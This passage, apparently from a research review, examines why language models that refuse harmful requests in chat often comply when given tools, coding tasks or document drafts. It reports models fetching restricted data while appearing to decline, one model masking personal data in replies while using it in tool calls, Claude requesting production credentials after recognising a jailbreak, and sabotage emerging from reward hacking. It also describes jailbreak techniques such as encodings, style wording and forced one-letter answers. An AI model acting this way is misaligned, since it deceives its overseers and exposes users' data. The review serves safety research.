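The 79% is less surprising because Cartagena and Teixeira score only the final message, which the model writes after its tool calls. A model could therefore fetch restricted data and then decline to share them. The tool-encouraging prompt even instructed the model to call first and respond afterwards. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the call is already the violation, because a real database would have released the data by then. This is right when the access itself is forbidden, but a model that withholds what it fetched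 still prevents part of the harm. GPT-5.2 sometimes only appeared to withhold data, with placeholders for personal details in its replies but the real values in its tool calls.

Some of the models' written reasoning indicates that they had noticed the risk. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and decided not to bypass any security measures. It then requested four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unmonitored or silently monitored failures as cases where its reasoning indicated it had noticed the risk. It is unknown how reliable that search is, but the transcript is more direct evidence than Meguimtsop and Acuna had for research misconduct, because Claude recognised the problem and went ahead in the same run.

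#### Caution or avoidance of tools

Claude leads the table largely because it seldom used tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, the share free of forbidden calls ranged from 11% to 24% across models, and Claude's was the highest. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did better mainly by avoiding tools, and that the models' safety reasoning is similarly limited once they use them.

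This conclusion is too strong. A model should refuse a harmful request for data by making no call, so leaving out those runs removes most of the successful refusals. Avoiding tools would be worrying only if Claude also neglected them on legitimate requests. The control results don't show whether it did, because they count only forbidden calls (Claude made none in 648 runs) and not tool use in general.

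Avoiding tools better explains DeepSeek's odd result. The prompt that encouraged tool use raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, but its share of runs without any tool call also rose, from 7% to 35%. Among runs in which it did use a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. DeepSeek also made forbidden calls in 14% of the legitimate control runs, so some of its failures may reflect careless tool use.

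*Mind the GAP* has no chat-only condition, so it cannot measure how many requests a model refuses in chat but not when it has tools. Five of its seven kinds of harmful request also used jailbreak techniques, and only two were plain requests.

### Requests that models had refused in chat

Gupta and colleagues adapted this design to compare each request across formats. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each model received 384 harmful requests, each in three versions: chat, tool use, and tool use with more insistent wording. A tool call counts as unsafe if it breaks one of 20 rules, for example by asking for protected data or leaving a required approval blank.

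The counts below are calculated from the published rates. The third and fourth columns give conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that led to unsafe action. The last column gives the same share, under ordinary prompts, for requests the model had *not* refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe with tools | Unsafe with tools, under pressure | Unsafe with tools if not refused in chat |
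|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 289 | 150 (51.9%) | 190 (65.7%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 (28.7%) | 58 (34.7%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 (22.9%) | 67 (22.9%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 (13.2%) | 26 (10.7%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (9.8%) | 25 (9.8%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts. This is clearly true across models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost the same number of chat requests, but Qwen dropped more than twice as many of those refusals when it acted. Size does not explain the difference either. Command R, one of the two smallest models, had the lowest divergence between chat and action, though partly because it seldom used tools.

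Each of the five models, however, acted unsafely less often on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others. For Llama, the rates were 23% and 48%. Something that makes a model refuse a request in chat therefore also makes an unsafe call less likely, though it may just be how blatant the request is.

The insistent version made little difference to most of the models. Divergence rose by 14 points for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, did not change for Llama and Command R, and fell slightly for Gemma. Only Qwen's increase exceeds the reported margin of error of up to 9 points. Pressure is thus not the main reason the models stopped refusing, since most of the lost refusals had already disappeared under ordinary instructions.

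System prompts had a larger effect on several models, as the conditioned divergence under each shows:

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety instructions lowered divergence in every model, but by only 2 points in Mistral. Encouraging tool use raised it in Mistral and Command R and lowered it in the other three. Each percentage is based on at most 128 requests, so small differences may be due to chance. The system prompt was also present in the chat version, where it can change which requests the model refuses, so the columns don't cover quite the same requests.

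In *Before Retrieval Begins*, safety warnings and more restrictive tool descriptions also reduced harmful calls, by an average of 14 percentage points across six models. With both in place, the models still made calls on 6% to 72% of the harmful requests.

Because Gupta and colleagues reworded every request for each format, some of the difference may come from the wording. A request that names a tool may be clearer, more technical or more like an order, and any of these could change the model's response even if it had no tools.

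### Adding tools without rewriting the request

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the format alone. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, kept the text of each task the same, and varied only the surrounding instructions and the available tools. When they compared the conditions, they excluded tasks that hinted at a particular tool.

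The first condition was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. The third showed the model the tools but instructed it to answer in prose, and the last instructed it to carry out the task with the tools. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
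|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Average refusal across the eight models was 92% in chat and 94% with the agent prompt alone, so telling the models they were agents did not lower it. The average fell to 77% when tools were visible and to 53% when the instructions asked for a call. The presence of tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model. In a second version of the visible-tools condition, the agent prompt still told models to make calls, which conflicted with the request for prose, and the range was 35% to 88%.

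Most of these models would be hard to tell apart in a chat test. Seven of the eight refused 89% to 100% of the tasks in chat, but 10% to 79% when asked for a tool call.

In chat, a language model judged whether a reply was a refusal, while with tools, software checked whether the tested model had called one of the harmful task's functions. If every response without such a call counted as a refusal, a model that misused the tool format or answered harmfully in prose would have been scored as refusing, and the real loss of refusals would be larger than the table shows. The table could also overstate the loss, because the first call in a harmful task may be an ordinary search that does no damage by itself.

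Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could. A model that reasons before it acts might refuse more often, though Claude's transcript in *Mind the GAP* shows that a model can also reason its way to justifying the tool call.

Even with these reservations, the experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole loss to reworded requests. Tools by themselves appear to reduce refusal, and an instruction to use them reduces it further. Models still show some caution, however. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, three commercial models called the retrieval tool on 21% to 44% of the harmful requests, but on 93% to 99% of requests for a summary of the same pages. The tool and the address were identical, so the models were responding to what the user wanted done.

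### Coding agents

A coding agent makes tool calls and writes files that someone may later run. Harmful code can be complete without a sentence of explanation. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that placing a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average. The success rate reached about 75% in projects with several files, and up to a third of the outputs could run without changes.

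A harmful program that does not work is much less dangerous than one that does. The last of those figures means that most of the outputs could not be run directly, so the jailbreak success rate overstates how often a user would receive a usable program.

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Kumar and Maple (2026) obtained 8 harmful responses out of 816 in chat and 816 out of 816 in a longer coding workflow in GitHub Copilot. However, the two setups differed in much more than format.

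### Separate results for chat and agents

Anthropic now reports the two kinds of safety separately in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The two sometimes change at different rates. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Sonnet 4.6 in conversations about potentially harmful subjects. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also declined more harmless ones.

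Chat results can also get worse. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic tested malicious use of coding and computer-use agents separately, so agent safety doesn't have to be inferred from the chat result. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that coding and computer-use safety scores were between those of two previous models, and that the model responded somewhat worse to users who discussed suicide and self-harm.

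Results also vary within chat. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. A refusal on the website may therefore depend partly on instructions that another company's agent would not include.

These comparisons are between different models or different deployments. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' comparison, they don't pair each chat request with an agent version of it, so they can't show how often a Claude model with tools accepts requests it refuses in chat.

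Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) compared the effect of safety training on chat and agentic tasks. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. The result concerns a model's own misaligned conduct, not jailbreaks by users, but it is still evidence that safety training confined to chat can improve chat behaviour without fixing misbehaviour elsewhere.

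## Why refusal may be tied to the chat format

One common explanation for these lost refusals starts from how developers train models to refuse. It has three premises:

1. Refusal examples are mostly direct requests inside a chat template.
2. A model therefore learns to react to features of that format as well as to the harm that would result.
3. Other formats lack those features, or they demand a finished result more strongly.

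If all three hold, refusals should become rarer outside chat even when the potential harm is the same. This explanation is compatible with models also having learned something about harm itself, which they clearly have. Every model that Gupta and colleagues tested acted unsafely with tools less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests. Still, many of the refused requests led to unsafe action, and that needs explaining.

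### What developers disclose about refusal examples

Few developers publish enough about their safety training to show what the refusal examples look like, and the public recipes give mixed support for this explanation. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, harmful prompts were often one-sentence tasks, as the explanation assumes. The Beam developers, however, included tool-use tasks in their safety training.

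For most models, outsiders have to guess the training data from behaviour. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) acknowledged in *Jailbroken* that they could therefore confirm their hypotheses about GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 only indirectly. Claude refused every role-play jailbreak they tried. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. In that case, Claude had learned to react to the role play as well as to the harm.

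Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested seven model families in *When Style Breaks Safety* but could examine the tuning data of only one, OLMo. The other families' tuning data is undisclosed and may include drafts, code files and tool calls. Anthropic publishes separate safety scores for coding agents, so it evidently tests that format, but the scores don't show what the training contained. The premise about refusal examples is therefore plausible for older models but uncertain for current commercial ones.

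### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues use the term mismatched generalisation for a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. Pretraining includes nearly every kind of text, so a model learns to follow instructions in forms that may never occur among its refusal examples. It can then answer a harmful request in one of those forms even if it would refuse the same request in chat.

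The test used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered one of the plain requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. When both the request and the answer were in a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and Claude to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3%, mainly because it could not read the encoding, so the newer models' greater ability had made them less safe in this format.

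Unlike an encoding, an ordinary change of format doesn't hide the request, so the paper's test that asked for the same content as an encyclopedia article is a closer parallel to co-authoring. GPT-4 complied with 38% of these requests and Claude with none. A difference in safety training could explain this, but so could other differences between the models.

The hypothesis also risks becoming circular if the training data isn't available, because one can attribute any failure to a gap in the refusal examples and any success to their coverage. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the hypothesis and adds that safety training is prone to overfitting the patterns in its limited data.

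### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared two chat models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base models. They used a jailbroken model to produce harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They gave each pair of models the instruction $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer $y$, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token.

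The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_A$ is the chat model, $\pi_B$ the base model and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, the divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_A(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_A(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_B(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens can start an answer, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful reply. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2, using natural logarithms. If, later in the answer, the chat model gives one of two possible tokens 62% and the base model gives it 60%, the divergence is less than 0.001.

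For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. After the opening of a harmful answer, each chat model predicted the rest much as its base model did. Some of this decline might occur between any two models, because there are fewer plausible next words in the middle of a sentence than at its start. But the models' behaviour supports Qi and colleagues' interpretation. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

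The reverse experiment gave base models the opening of a refusal. Without that opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model for 85.4%. Across five refusal openings, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma. The base models had no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on declining.

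This suggests that safety training can take a shortcut, making a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Nothing in the usual training discourages the shortcut. People who write sample answers rarely write one that begins with harmful content and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

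If safety training has mainly made refusals more likely at the start of a chat reply, it may offer less protection in formats whose outputs normally begin differently. A code file begins with code, a tool call with a structured command, and a polished draft with its opening sentence, so a refusal would be out of place at the start of any of them.

Qi and colleagues did not test this step, since they used direct requests. Their results show where in the output refusal takes effect, but not which features of the input trigger it. A model could recognise harm in every format and still express each refusal in its first few words. When a user pastes a draft into a chat window, the model can also still begin its reply with "I cannot".

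A refusal at the start of an answer also doesn't always prevent harmful content later in it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. In 32 cases the model gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 90%, but in 22 of those it began by refusing and then wrote harmful content. The model's safety training had been deliberately damaged, so this rate is little evidence about released models. The result does show that a model can start a refusal without completing it, much as an agent's written refusal may not match its tool calls.

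### Missing chat markers

If refusal depends on the chat format, removing the chat template should weaken it. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal weakened in four open models when the template's markers were missing, but largely survived in three of them when the template was swapped for another model's. An earlier study of fine-tuned Llama 2 models, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), also found that chat templates were generally safer than plain-text ones.

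The swap suggests that most of these models will refuse as long as the input is recognisably a conversation. If refusal were tied to a model's own exact markers, any unfamiliar template should have removed it.

Missing chat-template markers cannot explain the failures on drafts in a chat window or on requests with tools, because both normally still use the chat template. If these formats lack a cue for refusal, it must be something else, such as a short question.

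### Harmless wording that weakens refusal

Xiao and colleagues tested whether harmless features of a request's wording affect refusal. A request such as "create a list of healthy snacks" has a subject, healthy snacks, and a style, a list. The researchers separated subject from style in 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, then gave 36 models each request with and without its style words. Attacks succeeded more often with the style words on 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while some Llama and Gemma models showed no change or a decrease.

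One weakness of the comparison is that a request without its style words may be only a noun phrase, such as "healthy snacks," which gives the model no clear task. The model might then describe the subject in general terms, which would count as safe. Some of the increase could therefore come from asking for something specific. Xiao and colleagues also report an increase in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns, so the way they split the requests is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

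Their evidence about why this happens is partly correlational. In the 35 models whose attention they could measure, greater attention to style words relative to the harmful subject tended to accompany larger increases in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.456. Neither this correlation nor Mou and colleagues' word-influence scores establish what causes the failures. In OLMo's published tuning data, word pairs from the styles that raised attack success occurred more often than those from styles that did not.

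Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless tasks. One version worded every task as a request for a list, and another worded every task as a request for a poem. Attack success rose sharply when the harmful test requests used the same style as the training tasks. The rise was much smaller when more of the training tasks had no style words. Whether the style words came before or after the subject made little difference.

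A larger experiment used 10,000 harmless tasks per style and tested three models on harmful requests in the matching style. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, when training included no safety examples.

| Style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
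| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal in general, so not all of each increase is due to the matching style. To account for this, the smaller experiment compares matching styles with other styles, at least for lists and poems. Together, the two experiments show that a model can learn to associate a form of writing with compliance, even from harmless examples.

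That differs slightly from learning to refuse only in chat. These models already had refusal training, and only the number of harmless training examples in a particular style changed. Released models have similarly been trained on many examples of editing, summarising and coding. If few of those examples ended in a refusal, the task itself could become a cue to help. Xiao and colleagues propose matched safety examples, which address this imbalance.

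Models still react to the harmful part of a request in other formats. *Before Retrieval Begins* varied the topic, the requested action and the level of detail in requests to agents. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. The neutral versions also differed in wording, so the 19 points don't measure the effect of harmfulness alone. But a model that had learned to refuse based only on features of the chat format would probably not have called the tool less often when the requested action was harmful.

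### The refusal direction

Behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a model has overlooked the harm or noticed it and helped anyway, so researchers also study models' internal activity. At each layer of its computation, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Averaging these vectors over many harmful requests, averaging them over harmless ones and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction,

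$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The activity of a vector $h$ along this direction is the number $a = \hat r \cdot h$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. Researchers can remove this activity by replacing $h$ with $h - a\hat r$, or increase it by adding a positive multiple of $\hat r$.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one such direction effectively disabled chat models' refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers therefore call it the refusal direction. Together, the two results are evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

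A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for unclear requests, and found that they had different directions. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal along separate internal directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' internal judgement of harm. A model could therefore recognise that a draft is harmful and still finish it.

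### The refusal direction when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues used chat requests to find this direction in the five models they had tested for conditioned divergence. They then measured activity along it just before the model began its response, both in chat and with tools. The average was lower with tools in four of the five models.

They also tested whether low activity predicted an unsafe call, using a measure called AUC, short for area under the curve. Take one run with an unsafe call and one without, at random. Here the AUC is the probability that the run with the unsafe call has the lower refusal activity. For $n_u$ unsafe runs with activities $a_i$ and $n_s$ other runs with activities $b_j$, and ignoring ties,

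$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } a_i < b_j}{n_u\, n_s}.$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every unsafe run has lower activity than every other run. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.86, so the measurement is informative but far from conclusive in a single case.

Prediction does not establish cause, so for each request with tools, the researchers reset the activity along the refusal direction to its value in the matching chat request. The last two columns show how many of the unsafe calls this removed, and how many disappeared because the model made no call.

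| Model | Average activity with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls removed | Removed because no call was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Lower | 0.81 | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Lower | 0.76 | 20% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | Lower | 0.77 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lower | 0.79 | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No clear change | 0.86 | 13% | 9% |

Gemma's 90% figure is based on only about 39 unsafe calls. In the other four models, most unsafe calls remained. Making no call is a proper way to refuse a harmful request, so those cases count as successes. But stronger interventions along the same direction also suppressed harmless tool use. Gupta and colleagues found no setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls without greatly reducing harmless calls or coherent output.

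For Llama, low activity along this direction was a good predictor of which requests would lead to unsafe calls, with the highest AUC of the five models. But Llama's activity was no lower on average with tools than in chat, so a drop along this direction cannot explain why it refused less often with tools.

The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some of these models. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In Qwen, removing the direction also cut unsafe tool calls from 46% to 23.5% of requests. Restoring activity along the direction reduced them too, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model's ability to call tools.

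The researchers derived the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones. They checked that the two comparisons gave similar directions, but the match was not exact, so the lower activity with tools could mean either that the models detected less harm or that they were less likely to refuse when they detected it. The rewording of the tool requests may also account for part of the drop.

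*Before Retrieval Begins* found a similarly uneven connection between refusing in text and calling a tool. Strengthening the text-refusal direction changed the rate of harmful tool calls in four of seven models. It lowered the rate by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B. Text refusal and tool use seem to share some internal mechanisms in several models, but the amount and kind of overlap differ between them.

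### Competing objectives

A rival explanation is that the model may detect harm in any format but still comply because its training goals conflict. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and Wei and colleagues call such conflicts "competing objectives". On this view, a request to finish a document gives more weight to following instructions, so the model completes the document despite its harmful content.

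The conflict between safety and a model's other goals is part of ordinary training. Wei and colleagues point to the reinforcement-learning method behind early OpenAI chat models, which rewarded good answers but also penalised large departures from the base model. With this method, safety competes with other goals even during safety training. More data or a larger model would not remove the conflict.

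Researchers tested the idea by changing the instructions attached to the same 32 harmful requests. When the instructions restricted the answer in ways that made ordinary refusals difficult, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 25%. When they reversed the instructions, the rate fell to zero. Since the requests stayed the same, the effect must come from the instructions.

#### A demand for one letter

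*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that keeps the chat template. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each received 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both in multiple-choice form and as open questions without the answer options.

Llama refused open questions about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. In multiple-choice form, Llama answered the questions it usually refused about as accurately as the rest, so it had the knowledge and used it when it only had to choose an option.

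To find the cause, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and built up the multiple-choice prompt in steps. They measured the probability that Llama's response would start with "I", the first token of 99.5% of its refusals but only 1.7% of its other answers. With only the question and options, the probability was about 0.5. It was between 0.34 and 0.52 when they added a sentence introducing the question as multiple choice, and fell to about 0.05 when they added an instruction to reply with only a letter.

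This is good evidence that a demand about the output can suppress refusal without any change in the chat markers or the subject. On the questions Llama usually refused, its internal activity was only about a third as aligned with the refusal direction in the multiple-choice version, close to the level for harmless requests. The same comparison was much less clear in Qwen.

The researchers then switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letter. Attention heads are the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. The probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off other heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The heads that produce the letter seem to compete with refusal, but turning them off restored only a small part of it in Llama and none in Qwen.

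Replying with a letter also differs from finishing a harmful draft in that it confirms an option the user supplied and adds no explanation, so a model might reasonably be less cautious about it. The experiment shows that output demands can suppress refusal, but the effect may be larger or smaller for tasks that require detailed harmful text.

#### Recognising harm without refusing it

Meguimtsop and Acuna's results on research misconduct and Claude's written reasoning in *Mind the GAP* both suggest that models can recognise harm and help anyway. Tian and colleagues found an extreme case after fine-tuning three coding models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then gave harmful output for 97 to 98% of harmful test requests, but a simple classifier trained on their internal activity could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.97 in the later layers.

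Such a classifier can detect information in the model even if the model doesn't use it. Harmful and harmless requests also tend to contain different words, so a classifier could separate them easily even if the model had no concept of harm. The result therefore rules out only the simplest explanation of failure, in which all information about harm has disappeared. It doesn't prove that the model took the harm into account when it complied.

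Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can also operate together. Xiao and colleagues' training experiments suggest that training a model on harmless examples in a particular style makes it more likely to comply with requests in that style. A demand to complete a document may therefore have the most influence in formats where the model has often practised finishing tasks but rarely practised refusing them. The competition between helping and refusing would then depend on the training data.

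### Documents with no assistant

A third explanation builds on Anthropic's persona selection model. Most documents a model learns to continue contain no assistant who could object to what comes next. If refusal belongs to the Assistant character that chat training brings out, a model continuing a manual or code file may be writing as an author who would not refuse.

A debate under the essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* shows how this view differs from mismatched generalisation. The essay argues that refusal training has taught models "narrow proxies" for the rule against helping people cause harm. A commenter replied that in many jailbreaks the assistant character keeps its values but is no longer the one answering. The essayist answered that users need the whole system to be safe, whichever character is writing. That is the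 right standard for safety, but the commenter could still be right about why these jailbreaks work.

The evidence from chat markers fits this view well. Refusal weakened when the markers were missing, but often survived under another model's template, which still indicates that an assistant is about to speak. Qi and colleagues' results with base models fit too, since a few words in the voice of someone declining prevented most harmful answers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) makes the corresponding claim about internal processing in its title, but its refusal direction comes from single-turn chat prompts with a system message introducing a helpful assistant, so the direction may describe only how that assistant refuses.

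HarDBench is harder to reconcile with the missing-assistant view. Its attacks succeeded far more often with the task framing, which addresses the model as an editor and so gives it a role. If a document without an assistant were the main danger, the drafts should have been most dangerous without that framing.

Agents that refuse in writing while making the forbidden tool call are another problem for this explanation, because an assistant is plainly present in those cases. The explanation is therefore most plausible for bare text and code completion, and least plausible for the chat-window drafts and tool calls that provide most of the evidence on lost refusals.

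### Observations that would separate the explanations

A simple model shows why refusal rates alone cannot decide between these explanations. Suppose a model refuses when

$$h + c > d,$$

where $h$ is the weight it gives to recognised harm, $c$ is the extra weight that chat features give to refusing, and $d$ is the pull towards completing the task. With invented values of $h=3$, $c=2$ and $d=4$, it refuses in chat. In another format, it would comply if the chat features disappeared ($c=0$), if the demand grew ($d=6$) or if it recognised less of the harm ($h=1$). The observed behaviour would be the same in all three cases. If no assistant is present, the model may never make this comparison at all.

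Changing one factor at a time would help tell the explanations apart, because they predict different results. The table shows what each would predict if it were the full explanation.

| Test | Missing chat features | Stronger task demand | No assistant present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bare file inside a chat template | More refusals | Little change | More refusals |
| Keep the format but remove the demand to finish the task | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
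| Add an equally strong demand to a direct request | Little change | Fewer refusals | Little change |

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. The work on chat templates suggests that using chat markers rather than bare text affects refusal. The models tested by Rodríguez and colleagues refused most often in ordinary chat, less often when tools were visible but the request was for prose, and least often when the request was for a tool call. Neither the presence of tools nor the demand for a tool call therefore explains the whole drop in refusals.

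Epifantsev and colleagues' letter instruction is close to the last test, and its result supports the explanation based on task demands. HarDBench lacks the matching test for drafts, which would be a direct request for equally complete instructions.

Training on refusal examples in the new format would be a less decisive test, because all three explanations predict that it would improve refusal in that format. The examples could supply a missing cue, strengthen refusal relative to competing behaviors, or teach the model to bring an assistant into a document. It would be more useful to test whether the improvement extends to formats with similar demands but different layouts, or to formats with similar layouts but different demands.

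Measuring a model's refusal separately from its recognition of harm would help explain cases that behaviour alone cannot. If the harmfulness signal stayed high on a draft while the refusal signal fell, the model would have recognised the danger without acting on it, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. If both fell, the new format would have interfered at an earlier stage. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer, but many jailbreaks disguise the request, and an undisguised draft might leave the harmfulness signal intact. To test this, researchers would need to record both signals for the same content presented as a chat question, a draft and a tool request, with equally strong demands in each.

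## Which training carries over to new formats

Developers can add harmful examples only in the formats they think of, so it matters whether training in one format also protects the model in others. HarDBench is the clearest controlled test of this, because Kim and colleagues compared training on direct requests with training on drafts.

### How Kim and colleagues trained the models

The researchers trained on the 804 harmful drafts they had not set aside for testing and an equal number of harmless drafts on subjects such as food, electronics and career development. The same small model wrote both kinds of draft, and both came with similar instructions to revise the text and add missing details, so a model could not use the layout or the instruction to identify which drafts it should refuse.

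GPT-4o completed every draft, including the harmful ones. The researchers labelled the completion "rejected" and a stock refusal "chosen" for harmful drafts, and reversed the labels for harmless ones. Three annotators read 80 of the completions, and their judgements matched the expected label, safe or harmful, 97.4% of the time.

The main training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that needs only one answer at a time, labelled good or bad. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the original. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity

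$$q(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

measures how much more probable the answer has become. Leaving aside optional weights, KTO tries to increase

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(q-z)) & \text{if } y \text{ is chosen},\\ \sigma(\beta(z-q)) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $z$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the original model, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens. Once training has made a refusal much more probable than it was at the start, raising its probability further brings little gain.

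### Direct requests or drafts

For a second set of models, Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful drafts with harmful direct requests. The table shows the attack success rates before training and after each kind of training.

| Model | Direct requests: before | Trained on requests | Trained on drafts | Framed drafts: before | Trained on requests | Trained on drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
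| Llama 3 8B | 24.75% | 1.00% | 15.00% | 80.50% | 59.50% | 5.25% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.50% | 0.00% | 27.00% | 85.25% | 89.75% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.25% | 10.50% | 19.50% | 99.00% | 98.50% | 49.75% |
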